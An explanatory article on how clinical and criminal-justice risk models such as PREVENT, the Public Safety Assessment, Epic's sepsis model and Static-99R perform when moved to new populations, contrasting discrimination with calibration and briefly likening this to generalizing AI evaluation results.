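# How Well Validated Risk Models Transfer to New Jurisdictions, and What This Implies for AI Evaluation

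## What validation means for a risk model

A risk model is a rule that turns facts about a person into an estimated probability of a stated outcome, or into a score that stands for one. Doctors use risk models to choose treatments, and courts use them when deciding how to handle people awaiting trial. Researchers build a model from the records of one group of people, its source population, and then compare its predictions with what happened. If the comparison goes well, they call the model validated. When a hospital or court elsewhere wants to use the model on its own people, the target population, it has to judge whether it can rely on the earlier result. That depends on what the researchers measured and on whom, and the hospital or court can't learn either from the word "validated" alone.

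### A heart score and a court score

The American Heart Association developed the PREVENT equations in 2023 to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists their inputs as age, two cholesterol readings, blood pressure, a measure of kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and whether the person already takes a statin or blood pressure drugs. Men and women have separate equations. For a woman with average risk factors, the estimated risk of any cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, rises from 0.3% at age 30 to 17.4% at age 79.

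Decisions about cholesterol treatment use a narrower version that covers heart attacks and strokes. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise how the 2026 US guideline uses the result. The guideline recommends a cholesterol-lowering drug at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and a high-intensity statin at 10% or more. Between 3% and 5%, the doctor and patient discuss whether to use a drug. Below 3%, the advice is mostly about lifestyle, with exceptions for some younger adults who have high cholesterol or a high 30-year risk.

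The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) serves a similar purpose for people awaiting trial after an arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, publishes the scoring rules in *How the PSA Works*. The PSA uses nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, any other pending charge, three kinds of past conviction, recent and older failures to appear in court, and any past sentence to incarceration. It assigns points to each factor and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court hearing and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

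The PSA does not produce recommendations. Each court system creates a table that pairs the two scores with a level of release conditions, and APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives examples ranging from court date reminders to regular check-ins and electronic monitoring. The table does not include detention, and the judge makes the final decision.

Both tools were developed with data on very large populations. *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* reports that PREVENT was built with data on about 3.28 million US adults from 25 datasets and tested on another 3.33 million people from 21 other datasets. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the PSA was developed with 746,525 cases in which a court released the defendant, drawn from seven states, the District of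 Columbia and the federal courts. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, four states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) now use the PSA statewide. Of these, only Kentucky is among the seven states whose state or local data were used to build it. A state judge in Utah who uses a PSA score is therefore relying on a pattern that researchers found mostly in other places.

### Ranking people and getting the number right

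Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who had the outcome above people who did not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic. If every person who had the outcome is paired with every person who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the person who had it, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

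Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome. The simplest check is the O:E ratio, which is the number of observed events divided by the number the model predicted (the sum of everyone's predicted risks). A ratio below 1 means the model overestimated risk, and a ratio above 1 means it underestimated risk. *Assessing the Calibration of Actuarial Risk Scales* (Hanson, 2017), a primer for people who work with recidivism scales, uses the inverse, E/O, so readers need to check which ratio a study reports.

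A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Here are eight invented patients, with risks far higher than most clinics see so that a handful is enough:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Same risk, halved | Had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | yes |
| B | 60% | 30% | yes |
| C | 50% | 25% | no |
| D | 40% | 20% | yes |
| E | 30% | 15% | no |
| F | 20% | 10% | no |
| G | 10% | 5% | no |
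| H | 10% | 5% | no |

Three patients had the outcome and five did not, which makes 15 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The model ranks 14 of them correctly, so the AUC is 14/15, or 0.93. It misranks one pair because D, who had the outcome, got a lower risk than C, who did not. The predicted risks add up to 3 events, and 3 happened, so the O:E ratio is 1.

Halving every risk keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.93. But the model now predicts 1.5 events where 3 occurred, so the O:E ratio is 2. If the hospital treats anyone whose risk is 35% or more, it treats A, B, C and D with the original risks, including all three patients who needed it, but only A with the halved risks. The two versions would look equally good in a study that reported only the AUC.

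In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They point out that if all its risks were divided by 100, its AUC would stay the same, but doctors following it would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. They also report that when researchers tested the unaltered model on 894 women, it had an AUC of 0.91 and an O:E ratio of 1.23. "Validated" is a fair description of how it ranked the women, which it did very well, but a poor description of its risk estimates, because 23% more of the women had cancer than it predicted.

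Something close to the halving happened with heart scores when PREVENT replaced the pooled cohort equations. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues, 2019) had found that the older equations overestimated risk on average. A guideline table in Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) describes the two sets as similar in discrimination, but PREVENT tends to give the same patient a risk 40% to 50% lower. The guideline lowered the treatment limits to match, so 3% on PREVENT now picks out about as many US adults as 5% did on the older equations. A clinic that switched equations but kept its old limits would have unintentionally stopped offering statins to many of its patients.

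The O:E ratio has a blind spot of its own, because it is only an average. A model can predict the right total while giving high-risk people risks that are too high and low-risk people risks that are too low. The calibration slope picks this up. Write $\hat p$ for the predicted risk and $p$ for the rate at which the outcome occurs among people with that prediction, and fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

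The slope is $b$, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. For example, with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, people with a predicted risk of 90% have the outcome 75% of the time, and people with a predicted risk of 10% have it 25% of the time. The slope can be close to 1 even when the O:E ratio is far from 1. Halving small risks lowers everyone's log-odds by nearly the same amount, so a well-calibrated heart score with all its risks halved would still have a slope close to 1.

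Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give a real example of each fault. A model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, which they tested on 38,642 patients, had an O:E ratio of 1.01 and a slope of 0.72. A model of breast cancer recurrence had an O:E ratio of 1.27 and a slope of 1.10. They recommend reporting both numbers with a plot of observed against predicted risk. The plot for the heart attack model shows that its overestimates came at predicted risks above 20%, where doctors would probably treat a patient the same way whether the true risk was high or very high. Poor calibration is harmful near the point where a decision changes, and the model's predictions were good between 5% and 10%, where that point is more likely to be.

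In published work, "validated" often means only that the model still ranked cases well by risk. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe claims of validity based on an AUC above a target such as 0.7 or 0.8, and they see no scientific basis for such targets. Systematic reviews have found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. Unless a study reports calibration, it is safest to read "validated" as a statement about ranking.

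### Who was in the test

Internal validation tests a model on the same population it was built on, for example by holding back part of the data. It is good for detecting overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its dataset. But it is nearly useless for checking whether predicted risks are too high or too low on average, because fitting the model to that population makes its average prediction roughly match the event rate there.

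External validation tests a finished model, without refitting it, on people from another place, time or setting. Testing on a second sample from a similar hospital mostly shows whether the first result was due to chance. Testing in a different country, or testing a model developed in a hospital on family doctors' patients, measures transportability, the degree to which performance carries over from the source population to the target population.

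Local validation is external validation in the place where the model will be used. PREVENT's external validation was very large, covering 21 datasets, but it doesn't show how well the model predicts risk at a clinic whose patients resemble none of those datasets.

Populations differ in their base rate (the share of people who have the outcome) and, more broadly, in their case mix (the distribution of relevant characteristics such as age, severity of illness or criminal record). Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours across 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models also ranked patients somewhat better at the cancer centres. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* explains that case mix can change a model's performance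 even when each risk factor has exactly the same effect everywhere. A model can therefore perform poorly in a new place even if its developers made no mistakes.

APPR expects the PSA's ranking to hold in new jurisdictions but does not promise that the probabilities will. It calls the tool validated, citing a test on more than 500,000 further cases and later studies in many additional jurisdictions. In the places that supplied the data, a score of 1 on both scales went with a success rate of about 90%. According to APPR's guide for courts, a court new to the PSA can expect success rates to fall as scores rise, but it will not know what those rates are until it has used the tool and analysed its own results.

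Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that no model is ever permanently validated, since populations and measurements keep changing. They still consider past tests useful to a new user, and accept that good results from dozens of varied places, with little spread between them, would be reassuring, though no guarantee. Riley and colleagues likewise think that each additional success in a different setting makes success in an untested one more likely. Estimating how much more likely requires a record of many tests.

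### Decisions that need an order and decisions that need a number

Whether poor calibration matters depends on the decision. Suppose a probation office has 50 places on a treatment programme and 400 people who might benefit. It can give the places to the 50 people with the highest scores. Even if every predicted risk is double the true one, the same 50 people get the places. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, holds that almost all decisions about this group are of this kind, including how to allocate treatment and supervision, and that ranking by risk scale is robust across samples. But ranking alone is enough only when everyone on the list comes from a single population. If several towns with different base rates share the 50 places, the same score may stand for different risks in different towns, so calibration matters again.

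Other decisions depend on a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a person is treated differently. Choosing a threshold involves a judgement about harms. Surgeons who use ADNEX often set theirs at 10%, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. (Net benefit, a measure of whether a model improves decisions, uses the same ratio.) If the true risk at a predicted 10% is only 5%, the surgeons have unknowingly accepted up to nineteen.

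Poor calibration can greatly change how many people are treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British heart scores with almost the same AUC, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated score would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

The clearest legal case is civil commitment, under which some US states detain people after they have finished a sentence for a sexual offence. Most of these laws imply some minimum level of risk, and Washington state requires that the person be more likely than not to reoffend, which means a probability above 50%. Ranking people by risk does not show whether someone meets that threshold. Helmus notes the irony that one of the most liberty-restricting decisions relies on a risk scale's least reliable output. On Static-99R, a widely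 studied scale for this group, the expected five-year reoffending rate runs from 1% at the lowest scores to 53% at the highest, and the rate for a given score varies between samples for reasons that researchers do not fully understand. Even the highest scores therefore exceed Washington's threshold by only three percentage points over five years, and a modest difference between populations would be enough to put them below it.

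The PSA falls somewhere in between, because what it has to get right depends on how a court uses it. A court that uses it to allocate a few monitoring places only needs it to rank defendants correctly by risk. But if the court releases everyone with a score of 1 without conditions because nine in ten such people succeed, it is relying on a probability estimated in another jurisdiction.

Developers and regulators of AI systems face a similar problem. An AI evaluation tests a system under one set of conditions, and people use the result to predict how the system will behave under others and to justify using it there. Hospitals and courts have used risk models this way for decades, and researchers have often gone back to check whether the results held.

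## How clinical risk models have performed in new populations

Researchers at Tufts Medical Center in Boston keep a registry of 1,382 published models for people who have cardiovascular disease or may develop it. In 2017 they searched the papers that cited these models for external validations, which test a model on new people. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the full report on the project, counts 2,030 validations, or about 1.5 per model. But one model had 94 of them and 58% of the models had none, so there is no evidence of how most of these models perform on new people.

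### How much ranking ability models lose

The median AUC in the new populations was 0.73, against 0.77 on the models' own data. A drop of 0.04 looks small, but the useful part of the scale starts at 0.5, where a model is only guessing. The Tufts team therefore measured loss as a share of the distance above 0.5:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{original}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{new}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

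By this measure, a model that goes from 0.77 to 0.73 has lost 0.04 of its 0.27 margin above 0.5, or 15%. The median loss over the individual tests was 11.1%. This differs slightly from 15% because the median of many losses need not equal the loss between two medians. In the worst quarter of tests the model lost at least 32%, and in the best quarter it ranked people better than it had originally.

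The team also reported that 81% of the tests had an AUC below the original. That figure is probably too high, because it can't be true if a quarter of the tests showed a gain. By the team's own counts, 795 tests showed a loss and 352 did not, so about 69% were below the original.

Doctors on the team then graded how closely the patients in each test resembled the people the model came from, based on the setting, entry criteria, treatment, era and length of follow-up. The median loss was 3.7% in closely related populations, 9.0% in related ones and 17.2% in distantly related ones. This is probably the most useful pattern in the review for anyone considering a model for a new site. However, only 7% of the graded tests were closely related, and some of those used a held-back part of the original dataset, which is not really a new population. The grading also took a lot of clinical knowledge.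 For example, a grader has to know that a model built on emergency department patients may rank people less well on a ward, even in the same hospital and for the same disease.

The Logistic EuroSCORE, the model with 94 tests, estimates the chance that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Its AUC ranged from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.90, which is excellent. The other heavily tested models also varied widely. Some of this variation is due to chance. The median test in the review had 861 patients, of whom 68 had the outcome, while Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. According to a standard formula for sampling error, a model with a true AUC of 0.73 could have a measured AUC anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.80 in a test of that size.

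But chance variation of that size would not lower a good model's AUC to 0.48 unless the sample was tiny or the model really didn't work for those patients. In a much larger dataset of 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland, EuroSCORE's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, although its risk estimates were too high. The Tufts team concluded that one good or bad result is a poor predictor of the next.

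Models also seem to transfer better when they are developed well. The team rated each tested model for risk of bias, meaning flaws in the data or analysis that could make a model look better than it is. Models at low risk lost a median of 0.9% of their ranking ability, compared with 12% for those at high risk. Only 20 of the 556 models were at low risk, so this comparison depends on a small low-risk group.

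### Tests by people with no stake in the result

The registry review included only tests that researchers had chosen to publish. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) instead ran the tests themselves, applying 104 models from the same registry to patient records from publicly available clinical trials, for a total of 158 model-trial pairs. The median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the median loss of discrimination was 49%, more than four times the figure from published tests.

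The 49% loss overstates what an ordinary hospital should expect. Trials admit a narrow range of patients, whose similarity makes them harder to rank by risk, and Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the loss to this difference in case mix. Many of the trials were also old. But even half of 49% is about twice the loss in the published record, which suggests that the published record understates the loss.

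Similarity mattered here as well. The median loss was 30% when the trial's patients were related to the model's source population and 55% when they were only distantly related. Someone thinking of adopting a model with a published AUC of 0.80 could use the medians from both projects as a first guess:

| Evidence | New patients compared with the original ones | Median loss | An AUC of 0.80 becomes |
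|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests | Closely related | 3.7% | 0.79 |
| Published tests | Related | 9.0% | 0.77 |
| Published tests | Distantly related | 17.2% | 0.75 |
| Independent tests on trial data | Related | 30% | 0.71 |
| Independent tests on trial data | Distantly related | 55% | 0.64 |

The two projects graded similarity slightly differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The figures are medians, so half of the models did worse.

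The 104 models are not a random sample either. Gulati and colleagues started with 674 candidates but could run only 15% of them. They most often had to exclude a model because the trials had not recorded the data it needed. A hospital may also lack the data to run a model, and so be unable to measure its performance.

### Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme

Van Calster and colleagues say that calibration generally varies more from place to place than discrimination does. In the tests on trial data, the median calibration slope was 0.64, which means the predictions were much too extreme. If a model puts one patient's odds of the outcome at ten times another's, a slope of 0.64 means the real ratio is $10^{0.64}$, or about 4.4. The slope was better in related populations (0.77) than in distantly related ones (0.59).

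Gulati and colleagues also measured the average gap between predicted and observed risk. It was typically about half the outcome rate, whether or not the new patients resembled the original ones. In a population where 10% of patients have the outcome, that is an error of about five percentage points per patient. So a hospital whose patients resemble the original ones can expect better ranking of patients by risk and less extreme predictions, but it can't assume that the predicted risks will be accurate.

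The best-known heart scores have a simpler fault. Damen and colleagues pooled tests of three of them, from 38 studies: two versions of a model from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of residents of one Massachusetts town, and the pooled cohort equations that PREVENT later replaced. The pooled O:E ratios ran from 0.58, for men on both Framingham models, to 0.79, for women on the newer one. In other words, for every 100 heart attacks or other events that the scores predicted, between 58 and 79 happened. The calibration slopes were mostly close to 1, so the main problem was the overall level of risk. (The exception was the pooled cohort equations for women, with a slope of about 0.8.)

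To assess how this would affect treatment, Damen and colleagues compared predicted and observed risk in groups of people with similar scores. The US guideline at the time suggested considering treatment at a ten-year risk of 7.5%. For 82% of people, their group's predicted and observed risks fell on the same side of that threshold. For 17%, the predicted risk was above it and the observed risk below, which suggests overtreatment, and for 1% the reverse was true. Overestimation was worst among people at high risk, many of whom would have qualified for treatment anyway.

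These scores do not always err in the same direction, so a clinic cannot correct them simply by subtracting a third. The pooled cohort equations predicted too few events in some Chinese and Korean cohorts. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction models in the Chinese population* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) pooled more of the Chinese evidence and found that the same equations overestimated risk in men and underestimated it in women. A single correction for the whole country would therefore have increased the error for one sex.

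Chinese researchers built their own model, China-PAR, from data on about 21,000 people in several provinces. It does very well on average, with O:E ratios of 0.99 for men and 1.10 for women according to Guo and colleagues. But it overestimated risk in a study in Inner Mongolia. A country as large as China contains many populations, so a national model that is accurate on average can still be wrong for the patients at a particular clinic.

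### What one more hospital should expect

A pooled average describes a typical site, whereas a hospital needs to know about its own. The prediction interval is meant for this. It gives the range in which performance at one further site is expected to fall, usually with 95% probability, and a common approximate formula is

$$\hat\mu \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average performance over the sites tested so far, SE is the uncertainty in that average, $\tau$ is how much true performance differs between sites, and $t$ is a multiplier a little above 2 when there are a couple of dozen sites. (For O:E ratios, researchers calculate the interval on the log scale.) Testing at more sites shrinks SE but not $\tau$, so if a model really works better in some places than in others, the interval stays wide however much data researchers collect. Studies more often report a confidence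 interval, which omits the $\tau$ term from this formula and describes only the average, so it can look reassuringly narrow even when sites differ a great deal.

The Wang model estimates the risk that a patient admitted with COVID-19 will die in hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of the model in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, which many people would call acceptable, but the prediction interval ran from 0.63 to 0.87.

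The pooled ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) was 0.65, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital whose patients' predicted risks added up to 100 deaths should have been prepared for anywhere from 23 to 189, and it could not have told from the pooled value where in that range it would fall. With 23 deaths, the model would have caused a great deal of needless alarm, and with 189 it would have missed almost half of them.

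The calibration slope was more consistent, averaging 0.50 with an interval from 0.34 to 0.66. The model's predictions were therefore very likely to be too extreme at any hospital that used it, and a new user could have expected this.

An interval can also be wide because it is based on few tests. China-PAR has such intervals, 0.57 to 1.70 in men and 0.23 to 5.16 in women. Part of their width reflects how little we know about the model, and more tests might narrow them.

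### A sepsis model in US hospitals

The heart scores are short, public equations. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, offers proprietary models that run inside that software. In 2018 it released one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

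In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and got an AUC of 0.63. Measured from 0.5, the score for random ranking, that is at most half the ranking ability Epic had reported.

However, the two figures measure slightly different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition that it considered more meaningful to patients and hospitals. Some of the gap therefore comes from the different definitions. But doctors need a warning about the illness itself, so the model's poorer performance under the clinical definition still matters to them.

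A later study looked at the model in nine hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the results for each hospital, which cover about 807,000 admissions. The AUC ran from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range at every hospital. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, at about 12% of admissions, probably needed the model most but had the worst results (0.54 and 0.56). The two with the least sepsis, at under 5%, had the best results (0.72 each). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

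Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients.

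The improvement is real, but it is not evidence that the model transfers well, because all four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how it would perform without that adjustment. The comparison with the old version also favours the new one. Epic trained the new version on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3 (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026), and Wong and colleagues used the same definition to decide who had sepsis.

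The test also left out some of the sickest patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new model's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The AUC of 0.82 does not cover them, and the model produced no usable score before they developed sepsis.

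Even after the local adjustment, sites needed different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60%, the University of Michigan would have had to alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of cases. With each site's own threshold, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

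The AUC also depends on what researchers count as one case. The figures of 0.82 to 0.92 come from counting each hospital visit as one case. When Wong and colleagues instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, which is closer to what a nurse looking at the screen wants to know, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86. Such choices may explain part of the disagreement between studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for earlier tests of the first version.

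### Models that kept their performance

The sepsis model is notorious, and it would be a mistake to judge every hospital model by it. Patel and colleagues collected 22 studies of Epic's models and compared the results with the company's own figures:

| Epic model | Epic's AUC | Independent AUC | Range between sites or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
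| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | one study |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration model, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had almost no drop in AUC on average. Its AUC was at least 0.72 in every study except one of 500 COVID-19 patients, where it performed very poorly. The readmission model also performed fairly well in general hospital patients, but it did no better than chance in a group of 467 people receiving injected antibiotics as outpatients. Both models performed worst in unusual groups of patients, which fits the pattern in the heart models.

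How clearly an outcome is defined does not by itself explain the differences. People can agree more easily on whether a patient moved to intensive care than on whether a patient had sepsis, but a missed appointment is also a clear event, and the model that predicted missed appointments lost more than half of its ranking ability.

Models for diagnosing ovarian cancer have done even better. In the 17-centre study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, their AUCs were between 0.90 and 0.95 at specialist cancer centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 elsewhere. Even the lowest of these is higher than the AUCs of most heart models on the data used to develop them. The two kinds of centre saw very different patients, so this was a fairly demanding test of how well the models rank patients by risk. Diagnosing a tumour is easier in one respect, because it is already malignant or benign when the doctor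 examines it, whereas a heart score has to predict what will happen to someone over the next ten years.

PREVENT also performed well, at least within the United States. When its developers tested it on the 21 datasets they had set aside, the AUC was 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men, slightly higher than on the data they built it with. The calibration slopes were 1.03 and 0.95.

Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, took it abroad. They compared PREVENT with SCORE2, which the European guideline recommends, and QRISK3, which the British one does. They ran all three on the same 302,670 people in UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. With each model predicting the outcome it was designed for, the results were nearly identical:

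| Model | AUC, women | AUC, men |
|---|---|---|
| PREVENT | 0.743 | 0.687 |
| SCORE2 | 0.733 | 0.688 |
| QRISK3 | 0.724 | 0.695 |

PREVENT lost 17% of its ranking ability for women and 27% for men, compared with its developers' test. QRISK3 lost more, although British researchers had built it from British family doctors' records. Its loss for men was about 46%, based on an AUC of 0.858 in the original test. Populations within one country can evidently differ enough to affect a model's performance. UK Biobank's volunteers were healthier than the general public and mostly between 40 and 69, and it is hard to rank people by heart risk when they are similar in age. SCORE2's result is slightly less independent than the others because its developers had used UK Biobank as one of their 45 datasets, but leaving out those data made little difference.

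All three models mostly overestimated risk, and the overestimate grew with age and blood pressure. Kastrati and colleagues think doctors could reasonably use whichever model suits the information they have. That seems right for ranking patients, but the percentages are not interchangeable because the models use different definitions of heart disease. Among the same women, 4.2% had an event by QRISK3's definition and 1.6% by SCORE2's.

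### How far to trust the record

Some of these figures overstate how well the models perform. Many journals expect a paper on a new model to include an external validation, and Van Calster and colleagues worry that this encourages researchers to report one setting where the model did well. Consistent with this, the Tufts review found that tests published in the same paper as the model gave results about 10% better than tests by unconnected researchers. Nobody knows how the 58% of models that were never tested would have done. Perhaps many went untested because they were poor, in which case the typical published model is worse than the typical tested one.

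There is even less evidence on calibration. Only 53% of the tests in the Tufts review reported any measure of it. The most common measure was the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, whose p-value mostly reflects the number of patients in the study and doesn't show whether the risks were off by a tenth or by half. *Research inefficiencies in external validation studies* (Ban, Abel and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 studies that set out to validate one of the Framingham models, and 17 of them gave no calibration measure. Damen and colleagues asked researchers for missing numbers and still had to drop 18 tests from their O:E analysis. If researchers are more likely to omit calibration when it is poor, the true O:E ratios are further from 1 than the pooled ones, but this can't be checked from the published papers.

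The age of the evidence has a less predictable effect. Damen and colleagues pooled tests of heart scores in people who had joined studies between 1965 and 2008, and the Tufts registry includes no models published after 2015. Treatment has improved since then, so a clinic today should not assume that its O:E ratio will be 0.58 or 0.79. The evidence on hospital software is newer, but Patel and colleagues pooled only AUCs. Their comparison of Epic's models with the company's claims therefore covers how well the models rank patients, not whether 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the predicted outcome.

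## How criminal-justice risk tools have performed in new jurisdictions

Researchers have checked both the ranking and the predicted rates of one court tool in many places: Static-99R, the scale for sexual reoffending mentioned earlier. Its ten items include a man's age at release, his earlier sexual offences and whether any victim was a stranger. The points add up to a score from −3 to 12, with a median of 2. To get a probability, an evaluator looks up the score in a table of reoffending rates, known as norms.

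### One score, many reoffending rates

*Absolute Recidivism Rates Predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R Sex Offender Risk Assessment* (2012) pooled 23 samples with 8,106 men. Static-99R ranked men about equally well across the samples, but the reoffending rate at any given score varied widely. Helmus and Thornton (2015), in *Stability and Predictive and Incremental Accuracy of the Individual Items of Static-99R*, note that the predicted rate for a score of 2 ranged from 3% to 20% across these samples. In their view, this undermined the idea that each score has a single reoffending rate.

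The sample a man belonged to could change his predicted risk by about as much as six points on the scale. The current norms, in the *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021), put the five-year rate for ordinary correctional populations at 4.6% for a score of 2 and 31.0% for a score of 8.

The 2012 result on ranking was not fully independent. The scale's developers had built and first tested it on 8,106 men in 23 samples, evidently the same men. Better evidence came in 2021, when Lee and Hanson updated the norms with new data from California and New Jersey. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores?* summarises their analysis, which covered 12 samples and about 7,200 men. The analysis rests on a simple model of the probability $p$ that a man will reoffend:

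$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = B_0 + B_1(\text{score} - 2)$$

$B_0$ sets the risk of a man with a score of 2, and $B_1$ sets how steeply risk rises with each point. Lee and Hanson found that $B_1$ varied between samples no more than chance would produce, but $B_0$ differed significantly.

The individual items were less consistent than the total score. Helmus and Thornton examined them in 22 samples and found that about half predicted reoffending better in some samples than in others. Country was one of the most common influences, making some items more predictive and others less. The items mostly differed in how strongly they predicted reoffending, and seldom in direction, which may be why the total score still predicted reoffending across samples.

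### Choosing a reference group

Because the rates varied, the developers published more than one set of norms. The routine norms come from 12 samples of fairly typical men in the prison or probation system or known to the police. The high-risk norms come from five samples of men whom the authorities had already singled out. These men include Canadian prisoners held for their full sentence because officials thought them too dangerous for the usual early release, and Danish defendants sent for a psychiatric evaluation before trial. The evaluator has to decide which group a man most resembles.

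| Score | Five years, routine | Five years, high-risk | Twenty years, routine | Twenty years, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 8.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 25.7% | 31.2% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 31.0% | 36.3% | 50.3% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 48.4% | not given | not given |

The twenty-year figures are projections from the five- and ten-year rates, and the workbook treats them as close to lifetime risk. At low scores, using the high-risk norms instead of the routine ones more than doubles a man's estimated risk, but by a score of 10 the five-year estimates are the same. They converge because each extra point raises the odds of reoffending by about 45% in the routine norms and about 28% in the high-risk ones. The scale therefore also separates men less well within a group preselected as high-risk.

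The choice of norms can decide a civil commitment case. No five-year rate in the table passes Washington state's 50% threshold, but Helmus and colleagues point out that lifetime risk is the relevant measure in some legal settings. Over twenty years, a man with a score of 7 has a risk of 40.2% by one set of norms and 51.1% by the other, so two evaluators who agree on every item could still disagree about whether he passes the threshold.

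To choose a group, the workbook suggests measuring risk factors that Static-99R leaves out. In one example, a man scores 6 on STABLE-2007, a scale that draws on interviews and covers psychological and social problems. Routine samples average 7, so the evaluator uses the routine norms. In another, a man scores 30 on a different scale, where preselected groups average 27.2, and the evaluator uses the high-risk norms. According to Palo Alto University's summary, Lee and Hanson recommend the routine norms unless there is strong justification for the others, and add that the choice matters relatively little at Static-99R scores of 6 or more. That is fair for the five-year rates, but much less so for the twenty-year projections, where the two sets of norms differ by 13 percentage points at a score of 6.

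The high-risk norms are also based on much less evidence. They cover 860 men over five years and only 350 over ten, of whom 25 had a score of 7. Some of the raw rates are erratic. Of the men with a score of 2, 17.5% reoffended within five years, compared with 9.7% of those with a score of 3. The published norms smooth these rates with the model above. Four of the five samples are Canadian and the other is Danish, so an American evaluator who uses these norms in a commitment case is relying on rates from other countries.

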